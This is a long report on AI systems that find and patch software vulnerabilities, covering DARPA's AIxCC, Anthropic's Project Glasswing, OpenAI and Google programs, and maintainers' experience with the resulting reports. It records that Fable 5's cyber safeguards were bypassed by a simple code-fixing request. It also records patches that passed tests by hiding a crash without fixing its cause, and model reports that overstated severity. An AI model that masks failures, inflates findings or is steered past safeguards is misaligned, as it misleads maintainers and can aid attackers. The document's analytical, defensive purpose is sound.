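However, engineering failures made some systems score below their capability. One Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori. Both scored little afterwards. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

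Even a patch that passes every automated test can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general patch-writing agents, and experts who reviewed the patches that passed rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause. One fixed a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. The top two teams did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches judged incorrect. Theori and the fourth-placed team got most of theirs wrong, largely because they submitted bursts of bad patches on a few challenges.

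Human graders caught these mistakes in the contest, but elsewhere a maintainer has to catch them. A later manual review of 630 AI-generated patches found that 20–40% were wrong despite passing all automated checks (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two newer models, both from 2026, on six real vulnerabilities and found that they rarely produced a complete fix without side effects. The researchers chose complex, high-impact flaws, so the failure rate on routine ones may be much lower.

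### Who paid

Government prizes were far larger than the companies' donations. DARPA (2025) says that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in model credits for the final, or $50,000 for each of the seven teams. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, put the prizes at $29.5 million, so the companies' combined $1.05 million in credits equaled about 3.6% of the prize money. Each finalist had received $2 million after the semifinal, and the top three then shared $8.5 million more. ARPA-H's widely reported $20 million cannot simply be added to the prize total, because ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* describes it as covering both prizes and help with putting the technology to use.

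The companies gave smaller credits for the semifinal, and The Record reports that 39 teams had access to their tools at that stage. On the most generous reading of DARPA's description, each company gave every team $5,000, which adds $195,000 per company. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would then have given $545,000 each over the whole contest. Together, that would equal 5.5% of the prize money.

Sabin (2025) wrote in *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI had each provided more than $1 million in credits for their AI models. DARPA's figures do not support this, and the most likely explanation is that somebody mistook the combined $1.05 million for each company's share. The teams also had model budgets worth up to $700,000 in all for three practice rounds and the scored round, and Kim and colleagues don't say who paid for them. Even if the three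 companies split that cost evenly, each would have given less than $800,000 in total.

Microsoft might have given more than $1 million, though in cloud computing rather than AI models. Each finalist had $100,000 to spend on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, during development, and up to $175,000 more across the four rounds. The total for all finalists was as much as $1.9 million, but the teams did not use all of it, and it is unclear how much Microsoft donated and how much DARPA bought.

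These totals leave out staff time, which none of the companies has priced, and they count credits at face value.

### From the contest to real software

The systems' first real-world test came during the final, when they found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, before anyone had finished checking and reporting them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that specialists working for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a nonprofit that organizes security reviews, reproduced 27.

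Not all 27 findings needed a security fix. Some projects had already fixed the flaw by the time the specialists reproduced it, and other findings were not ones the project considers security problems. For example, the developers of Apache POI, which reads Microsoft Office files, tell users to expect errors when processing documents, so they don't count an input that merely triggers an error as a vulnerability.

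DARPA and ARPA-H offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agencies had awarded $830,000, or 59% of the pledge, by the end of the program in March 2026, and the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. The teams had to adapt their systems for this work, in part because people now had to read the reports, which a scoring program had previously processed.

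Several teams have published their own records:

| Team | Flaws found after the contest | Fixed by the projects |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing Brain (fourth place) | 62 in 26 projects, 43 confirmed | 36 by February 2026 |
| Team Atlanta (first) | 25 in 16 projects | 9, with 8 more in progress |
| 42-b3yond-6ug (sixth) | 22, of which 12 concern the Linux kernel | Not stated |

Together, the first two teams report 45 fixes. Some of the flaws they fixed are probably among the 83 from the prize program, so adding the totals would count those flaws twice. The fixes also vary in importance. FuzzingBrain lists six in CUPS, a widely used printing system, but two of them appear to be in code for testing CUPS rather than in the part that prints.

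All seven teams released their systems as open source, but for months few other people could use them. In March 2026 Chin and colleagues called them "largely unusable outside their original teams". The systems relied on the contest's cloud setup, which the organizers had shut down after the final. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Partial exceptions included a version of Trail of Bits' system that runs on a laptop.

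Chin and colleagues built a framework, OSS-CRS, that lets people run and combine the systems on their own computers. They moved Team Atlanta's system to it and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, took on OSS-CRS in April 2026. By then, developers had integrated the bug-finding parts of all seven systems, but OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) still listed real-world deployment as a future step. Work on running the systems remotely was waiting for a cloud account.

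Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower still. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some operators did not understand how the technology would work on their equipment, some thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others wanted the technology but could not get permission. Trail of Bits had more success working with the Department of Health and Human Services on medical devices, and says the project has fixed many vulnerabilities. DARPA has also remained a customer. In September 2026 it chose Theori's system to examine messaging applications that the military uses, according to Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026).

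### How much difference the companies made

The contest could not have produced these results without the companies' models. Six of the seven systems together found 22 planted flaws that the ordinary fuzzer missed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mostly to language models. Every team also used language models to write patches. About 94% of the model spending in the scored round went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

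But the models were already on sale, so the effect of the donations depends on whether the teams would have bought them anyway. The finalists probably would have, since each had $2 million in prize money and the $150,000 in development credits was worth 7.5% of that. The rules also let teams exceed their credits by paying the difference. In the scored round, the teams spent about $82,000 of the $350,000 available for models, so the budget did not limit them there either. The teams that spent most on models did tend to score highest, but this is weak evidence that more credits would have helped, because a system that crashed stopped both spending and scoring.

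Free credits probably mattered more before the semifinal, when most teams had not yet won anything. A university group might have entered without them, but it could not have experimented as much.

Some of the companies' other help was harder to buy. Anthropic's standard limits on how quickly a customer could use its models were too low for systems working on several projects at once, so the organizers negotiated limits more than four times as high. Google's most valuable contribution may have been OSS-Fuzz, which it launched in 2016. The organizers built the challenges on OSS-Fuzz's harnesses and build instructions, and OSS-CRS uses the same format to reach more than 1,000 projects. But OSS-Fuzz can't be credited to the contest, because Google would have run it anyway.

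The government funded most of the work that the market had not. It paid teams to spend two years building complete systems, and DARPA secured their agreement to publish the code. The contest is therefore good evidence that AI can strengthen defenses, but not that developers will fund them unprompted. The companies have since begun larger efforts of their own. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported a single run that validated and generated patches for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, at an API cost of $1.2 million, more than the three companies' combined credits for the DARPA final. OpenAI has also worked with the contest's runner-up, Trail of Bits, whose *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a joint project that submitted 64 proposed code changes to open-source projects in its first week.

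## Company programs that use AI to find software flaws

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run programs that use AI to look for flaws in software people already depend on. DARPA's contest, by contrast, had planted flaws, fixed rules and an end date. The largest company program by announced value is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which since April 2026 has given selected organizations access to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

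The models behind these programs have improved quickly. On CyberGym, an academic test of flaw-finding, language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

### How a model searches a codebase

A browser or an operating system contains far more code than a model can process at once, so other software has to divide up the work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from May, describes the tools the company and its partners built for this. One maps the code and picks out the parts an attacker would probably target. Another starts many copies of the model, gives each one a part to search, then sorts the findings and writes reports.

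A use-after-free is a flaw in which a program uses memory it has already released. For example, a program may set aside memory for an image and release it when the user closes the image, but keep the old address. If an attacker can place data at that address before the program uses it again, the program treats the attacker's data as its own. The release and the later use may be in different files, so a model looking for the flaw has to trace what happens to the memory across the program. The model then tries to prove the flaw exists with an input that crashes the program, as the DARPA systems did, and revises its guess if the program doesn't crash.

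The model needs a reliable way to check whether it has succeeded. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Anthropic researchers Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call a tool that does this a "task verifier" and say verifiers helped them find the Firefox flaws described below. They tested patches in much the same way as the DARPA teams, and they don't guarantee that a patch that passes is ready to use.

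Reading code can reveal flaws that fuzzing misses. At the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic reported a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, and said automated tools had run the faulty line five million times. Running a faulty line exposes the fault only when the program is handling certain values, which a fuzzer may never produce.

### The Firefox results

The best-documented search took place in early 2026, when Anthropic worked with Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser. The researchers chose Firefox because it is complex and unusually well tested. They first asked Claude Opus 4.6 to rediscover known flaws in old versions. It reproduced a high percentage of them, but some may have been in its training data, so the researchers then had it search the current version for unreported flaws.

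After twenty minutes, the model reported a use-after-free flaw in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the flaw before sending it to Mozilla. While they did so, the model found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged the researchers to send all their findings in bulk without checking each one.

In two weeks the model found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. The whole effort covered nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports, so about one report in five described a recognized vulnerability. Some of the others were unrelated to security. Mozilla fixed most of the issues in Firefox 148, which it sent to hundreds of millions of users.

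Mozilla later tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Glasswing, and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. That is about 12 times as many as in the first search, but the two searches were not a controlled comparison of the models. Mozilla had gained experience with the method in between, and Anthropic did not report how much time or computing the second search took. The second result suggests that the first search missed many vulnerabilities, even though Firefox is one of the most carefully tested programs.

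Ben Asher and colleagues also tested whether Opus 4.6 could attack Firefox using the flaws it had found. In several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, it succeeded with two flaws. Both attacks worked only in a test version without some of the browser's usual protections. On March 6 the researchers published their conclusion that defenders had the advantage for the moment, but that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last. On April 7 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at both finding and exploiting flaws.

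### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access to Mythos Preview, which they could use on their own products and on open-source code.

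Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model credits. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model processed and $125 per million that it generated. Anthropic also said it had donated $4 million in cash. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers with security, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects.

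Some of this money may not have been new. Three weeks earlier, the Linux Foundation (2026) had announced $12.5 million in grants, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would manage, from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind, so the seven donors represent five corporate groups. An equal split among the five would be $2.5 million each. Anthropic's donation through the Linux Foundation may therefore have been its share of the March grants, and adding the two sums could count the same money twice.

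By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story, gives a later total of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, based on a survey of some of the partners. Anthropic expected the true number to be at least five times higher. That estimate is less reliable than the count, because partners who found many flaws may have been more willing to answer.

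The figures for open-source software are better evidence of Mythos Preview's accuracy, because outside firms did most of the checking. Reviewers assessed 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had judged.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the program "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that almost none of the dangerous ones had been patched. He also criticized Anthropic for withholding details. Some of this secrecy was justified, because security researchers normally keep a flaw secret until users have had time to install a fix, but it left outsiders with totals they could not check. As independent evidence of the model's quality, Anthropic cited the UK's AI Security Institute, which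 found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. Those tests measure how well a model attacks a network, though, so they don't settle which model is best at finding flaws in code.

Anthropic (2026) later conceded part of the point about results, writing in October that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

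### How access to Mythos widened

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect over 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

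On August 21 Anthropic announced a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for open-source security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) specifies that the fund provides Claude credits and no cash. The fund supports patching in widely used projects, automated scanning that other projects can copy, and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to begin with a few large pilot grants and had not yet named any recipients. Together with the launch package, the fund brought Anthropic's announced support to as much as $135 million in credits and $4 million in cash.

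In the same announcement, Anthropic gave business customers indirect access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. They could have the model scan their own code through a product called Claude Security, and would see a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but could not give it other instructions. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way.

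In October it merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for vetted security professionals. The combined Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models:

| Tier | Who can join | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Work such as responding to attacks and analyzing malware |
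| Red Team | Organizations only | Also authorized attacks that test a system's defenses |
| Specialized | A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government, including existing Glasswing members | Testing safety-critical systems such as power grids and flight systems, with the fewest restrictions |

The Defense tier does widen access, because Anthropic accepts applications from individuals, including volunteer maintainers and people who hunt bugs for rewards. The same week, it launched OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects for free if their maintainers ask, and a program for critical infrastructure. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that Anthropic had offered models and technical help to more than half of the US states, though it is unclear how many had accepted. The infrastructure program was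 to start with a small group of providers, working with companies that know industrial equipment, such as Dragos and Rockwell Automation.

### OpenAI's programs

OpenAI began offering grants before Anthropic did, opening a $1 million cybersecurity grant program in 2023. In February 2026 it committed another $10 million in model credits, prioritizing open-source software and critical infrastructure. As with Glasswing, most of the announced support is free use of the company's own product.

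OpenAI's flaw-finding tool, Aardvark, reads whole codebases, reports vulnerabilities and proposes patches. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, December 2025) said that Aardvark was in private testing and had already found new flaws in open-source software. OpenAI planned to offer it free to selected noncommercial projects. To explain the urgency, the company cited its own tests, in which its models' success rate on hacking competition problems rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November.

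Later efforts put more emphasis on fixing flaws. In Patch the Planet, the joint project with Trail of Bits, engineers submit code changes to maintainers. OpenAI's Linux run in November generated a patch for each flaw it validated.

Trusted Access for Cyber controls who can use OpenAI's most capable models for security work. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) describes tiers for users ranging from people who want to secure their own code to organizations that protect many others. The more a model can do, or the less it refuses, the more OpenAI requires of the user. Requirements can include proof of identity, legal assurances, minimum security standards and monitoring.

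OpenAI's plan also covers small hospitals, school districts and water utilities, which often lack the staff to use such a model. OpenAI intended to reach them through security vendors, industry bodies and federal programs. This is probably more realistic than offering them free credits, but the plan does not say who would pay the vendors.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google has relied more on running the tools itself. It runs OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service, and Big Sleep, an AI agent built by DeepMind and Google's Project Zero security team. In November 2024 Google reported that Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in the database engine SQLite, and that SQLite's developers had fixed it before it reached an official release. That month Google also said that fuzzing harnesses written by language models had helped OSS-Fuzz find 26 new vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL, which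 encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

DeepMind's CodeMender fixes software flaws. When Google announced it in October 2025, it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, and researchers had reviewed every patch before submitting it. Glasswing has found far more flaws, but CodeMender's 72 are fixes rather than reports.

With this approach, maintainers don't have to apply for access or learn a new tool, and Google doesn't have to give outsiders a model that could help them attack. But Google decides which software to search.

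As a Glasswing launch partner, Microsoft got early use of another company's model on its own products. It also contributed to the Linux Foundation grants, both directly and through GitHub. Meta was neither a named launch partner nor one of those donors, which is at least consistent with Mark Zuckerberg's view that defenders benefit most when capable models are available to everyone.

### Why the companies restrict access

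Anthropic's first reason for limiting access to Mythos was that it could not yet release the model safely. In May it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Its second reason was to give the owners of the most important software time to fix flaws before many other developers had comparable models, possibly without safeguards, which it expected within 6 to 12 months.

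Anthropic's ordinary models, by contrast, block most cybersecurity work. The company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the abilities a security team uses to fix a flaw can also help someone exploit it. A filter can't always distinguish these intentions from the request alone, so the program relies partly on knowing who the user is.

A dispute in June showed how hard it is to block the use of AI for cyberattacks without also blocking its use for defense. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with the cyber abilities blocked. On June 12 the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models, and Anthropic responded by disabling them for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government did not explain its concern in detail in its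 letter. The company believed that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards essentially by asking it to read some code and fix the flaws, which is also what defenders ask for. Anthropic argued that the flaws involved were minor and that other public models could find them too.

In its April plan, OpenAI criticized limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners". It argued that attackers would not wait, that criminals could already do damage with weaker models, and that national security depended on a wide range of defenders, but it did not propose open release either. By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the leading companies as converging on selective access, and Anthropic's October tiers resemble OpenAI's.

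Restricting access leaves many defenders without the most advanced tools. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need them, but Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported that even CISA, the federal cyberdefense agency, obtained full access only in June, about two months after the launch, and still had no clear guidance from the White House on using it.

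Gated access also complicates the claim that resilience can replace restrictions on developers. Glasswing gave defenders a head start only because Anthropic held the model back. It did so voluntarily, and no law required its competitors to do the same.

### Public benefit and commercial interest

Most of Glasswing's launch partners are large companies that used the model to secure their own products. The public benefits when Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw in software that hundreds of millions of people run. But these companies have strong reasons to do security work and can afford it, so many would probably have paid for Mythos if Anthropic had offered it for sale. The program probably makes more difference to open-source projects, which often have no security budget. Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, wrote at the launch that advanced security tools had been a luxury for organizations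 with large budgets and that maintainers would adopt the new ones only if they were free (Zemlin 2026, *Introducing Project Glasswing*). His foundation was a partner and received some of the donated money, but his description of maintainers' finances is hard to dispute.

Credits also introduce potential customers to a paid service. Glasswing participants knew from the first day what Mythos would cost when their credits ran out, and businesses that use it through Claude Security pay normal rates. The offers to individual maintainers work similarly. Willison (2026) notes in *Codex for Open Source* that Anthropic and OpenAI each gave maintainers of popular projects six months of a $200-a-month subscription. That is worth $1,200 at list price, and a maintainer who comes to rely on it must then pay or do without. The help is no less useful while it lasts, but the companies have a business reason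 to favor credits over cash.

Selective access also gives the developers power over the security industry. Axios observed that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the start, while rivals outside the program had to use weaker models. Anthropic suggested at the launch that it might eventually be best for an independent body to run such work, which would reduce this conflict of interest. Under the October program, Anthropic still decided whom to admit, and the government was involved only in the top tier.

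The developers are also helping to create the danger they offer to reduce. Anthropic argues that similar models will soon exist whatever it does, so it is better for defenders to have one first. That is a reasonable argument for Glasswing, since the model had already been built, but a weaker one for building the model, because each company that races ahead leaves everyone else less time to prepare.

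In August, OpenAI acknowledged some responsibility for funding cyber defense in an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The letter asks frontier developers to provide model access, training, hands-on support and "significant funding", especially for infrastructure operators with small budgets. More than 200 companies had signed by September 1, but the letter names no sums and, as *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026) pointed out, sets no binding targets. It proposes judging progress by how many organizations have protection, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. Those would be better measures than the figures the companies have mostly announced so far, which are the number of flaws found and the list price of the credits.

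## From bug reports to installed fixes

Anthropic publishes figures for most of the steps between finding a flaw and installing a fix, so its work on open-source software is a good place to see where the process slows down.

One flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic, the model built an attack that could forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity, so a criminal could have run a fake bank site that looked genuine. wolfSSL's developers have since fixed it. A flaw like this has to go through seven stages before users are safe:

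| Stage | What happens | Who does the work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A model reports a crash or a suspected flaw | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Outside review | A security firm reproduces the flaw, rates its severity and writes a report | One of six firms that Anthropic engaged | Presumably Anthropic |
| Report | The maintainer receives the report privately | The firm or Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic |
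| Acknowledgement | The maintainer replies | The maintainer | An employer, sponsors or nobody |
| Patch | The maintainer writes or approves a change and tests it | The maintainer | An employer, sponsors or nobody |
| Release | The project publishes a new version, and companies that build on it update their own products | The maintainer and those companies | The same, plus the companies |
| Installation | Whoever runs the software updates it | Businesses, public bodies and individuals | The same |

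The last two stages can be slow for a library like wolfSSL, because each manufacturer has to put the new version into its own devices and get the update to their owners.

Finders normally keep a flaw secret until 90 days after discovering it or about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes first. Users need time to install the patch because attackers can use a published fix to learn where the flaw was.

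### Where flaws pile up

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The totals on November 2 were:

| Stage | Flaws | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after review and 3,225 without it |
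| Acknowledged | 3,635 | 71.5% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of those reported |
| Installed by users | Not measured | |

Anthropic sent most of the 5,087 reported flaws straight to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for everything. These reports may include false alarms, so the reported flaws are not a subset of the 6,009 confirmed ones. Only 1,862 reports followed a review, which is 31% of the confirmed flaws. Some of the other confirmed flaws were duplicates, but Anthropic says many real ones are still waiting to be reported because it and its partners lack the capacity.

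Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and it does limit how many reports go out. But maintainers had replied to most of the reports they received and patched only one in eight. If Anthropic doubled its reviewing capacity, the main effect might be more reports waiting for a patch.

Between May and November, the share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, but the number without a patch tripled. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, copied the dashboard's early figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). On May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, or 6.1%. By November, Anthropic had reported flaws in 680 projects, and the number without a patch had risen from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers were patching about 23 a week, and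 at that pace they would need almost four years to patch the rest even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

Not everything in the queue needs a fix, so four years is probably too pessimistic. But the improvement in the rate looks a little better than it is. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that before the November update, the company found many duplicates among its reported flaws and stopped counting them, which reduced the denominator.

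In May, Anthropic said there were few patches because many reports were still within the 90-day window, some projects fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason has weakened with time. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no patch more than five months later, apart from any duplicates. Anthropic also said that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average is reassuring only if it includes flaws still waiting for a patch, and at the time maintainers had patched 75 of the estimated 530 flaws Anthropic had reported at those severities.

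### The dispute over the number of fixes

Patrick Garrity tracks Anthropic's findings for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he compared 37,966 findings with 217 fixes and called the result "a staggering failure".

Both 217 and 629 come from Anthropic, but they count different things. The 629 are reported flaws that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied to the report. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in a separate public ledger. For each finding in the ledger, Anthropic publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets people check later that nobody has altered the details. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the two sets of figures and treated the 217 as part of the 629.

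A flaw's details can stay secret after it is patched, which probably explains some of the gap but can't explain all of it. In early September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard and 202 marked fixed in the ledger. Eight weeks later, when most of the 45-day delays should have ended, only 15 more were marked fixed in the ledger. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, and some entries' statuses are probably out of date.

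So 629 is the better count of patches. Garrity's own research supports this, since he has found 442 CVEs (entries in the standard public catalog of vulnerabilities) that credit Anthropic, twice the number he says are fixed. A CVE doesn't always mean a patch exists, but the difference is large. He also wrote that fixes rose by only 15 between September and November, while the dashboard shows a rise of 208. However, outsiders can't check every flaw behind the higher number. When a project fixes something without an advisory, Anthropic relies on Claude to notice the patch.

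Dividing fixes by candidates makes the program look worse still. A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw the model produced, before anyone has checked it. Garrity's numbers give a fix rate of 0.6% of candidates, but 12.4% of reported flaws were fixed. Outside firms had not reviewed 83% of the candidates, and maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has told them about. A model that made twice as many guesses, with the same number of fixes, would halve the rate without making anyone less safe.

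Garrity is on firmer ground when he questions the 94.2% "true positive rate". Anthropic defines it as the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms judged real, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. That leaves out a lot:

- It covers only about a sixth of the candidates, and not a random sixth, because the firms review those rated high or critical first.
- It doesn't cover the 3,225 flaws that Anthropic reported without a review.
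- The firms decide what counts as real, and a maintainer who knows how people use the software may disagree.
- It doesn't measure severity. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and maintainers 51.3%.

The rate also can't show how many flaws the models missed.

Garrity also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs, and takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Anthropic may have done so, but this argument is weaker because one would also expect few attacks if projects fixed the flaws before attackers found them.

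The dashboard leaves out the partners' work on their own code, which is a large part of Glasswing. When Cloudflare fixes a bug on its own servers, its customers have nothing to install and may never hear about it. Cornelißen notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch what they find. The partners appear to be fixing a lot. In May Anthropic reported that a Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

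Companies also seem to fix their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, used an ordinary Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic says much of the difference is because a business can change its own code, while an open-source fix usually has to go through a volunteer. It did not say how serious the 2,100 vulnerabilities were, so the comparison is only about speed.

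### What maintainers say about the reports

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

The best-documented case is the download tool curl. Mythos first scanned it in the spring and reported five flaws as confirmed. In Garrity's summary, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real but low-severity vulnerability. Security Affairs' *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw* quotes curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, as concluding that the hype around the model "was primarily marketing". Curl was a hard test because security researchers had already examined it unusually thoroughly.

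In September, however, Anthropic's scanner found what Stenberg considered one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time. It was a use-after-free flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. According to *Scrutinize our assessments* on Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. They rated it high rather than critical because an attack would need several unlikely conditions and would most probably just crash the program.

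By October the team was getting more reports, from all sources, than it could handle. Stenberg wrote that the key maintainers felt overloaded and that "we must act to survive". Since October 26 curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more volunteers can help assess and fix them. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws, but curl still handles serious ones in private. Publishing a fix also creates more work, because researchers immediately use AI tools to check it for mistakes and to look for similar flaws in nearby code.

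Then, on November 5, Anthropic sent curl 45 reports of vulnerabilities in a single email. This time curl had asked for them, by joining OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. VulnCheck wrote in its post that curl had rejected 19 of 34 reports, but that was an interim count.

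Only 11% of the 45 reports described vulnerabilities, but 41 identified something that needed fixing. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability. Anthropic had itself rated 44 of them as low severity, so exaggerated severity was not the main problem. curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. The reports were still a lot of work. They were very long, most of the suggested patches needed more effort, and many of the problems were ones no user had ever run into. Eleven were still waiting for a fix when Stenberg wrote, and he was considering whether curl should stay in the program if the findings remained this trivial.

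Other maintainers have been more positive. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anton Arapov of OpenSSL said that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's, including those no human had checked, were as good as reports from people and sometimes better. He particularly liked reports that included a working attack, because an engineer could verify them immediately.

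### Skipping the review

Anthropic built OSS Scanner to address the shortage of reviewers. It sends the model's reports to participating projects without a human checking them first. In a test of an early version, penetration testers (people who attack systems with permission) examined 97 findings rated high or critical from 48 projects. Anthropic said that 85 met its standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid.

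That is 88% acceptable, compared with 11% confirmed at curl. The figures are compatible because the testers looked only at findings with the highest ratings, while almost all of those curl received had low ratings. The standards also differ, since outside testers check whether a flaw is real, while maintainers also check whether it could harm users.

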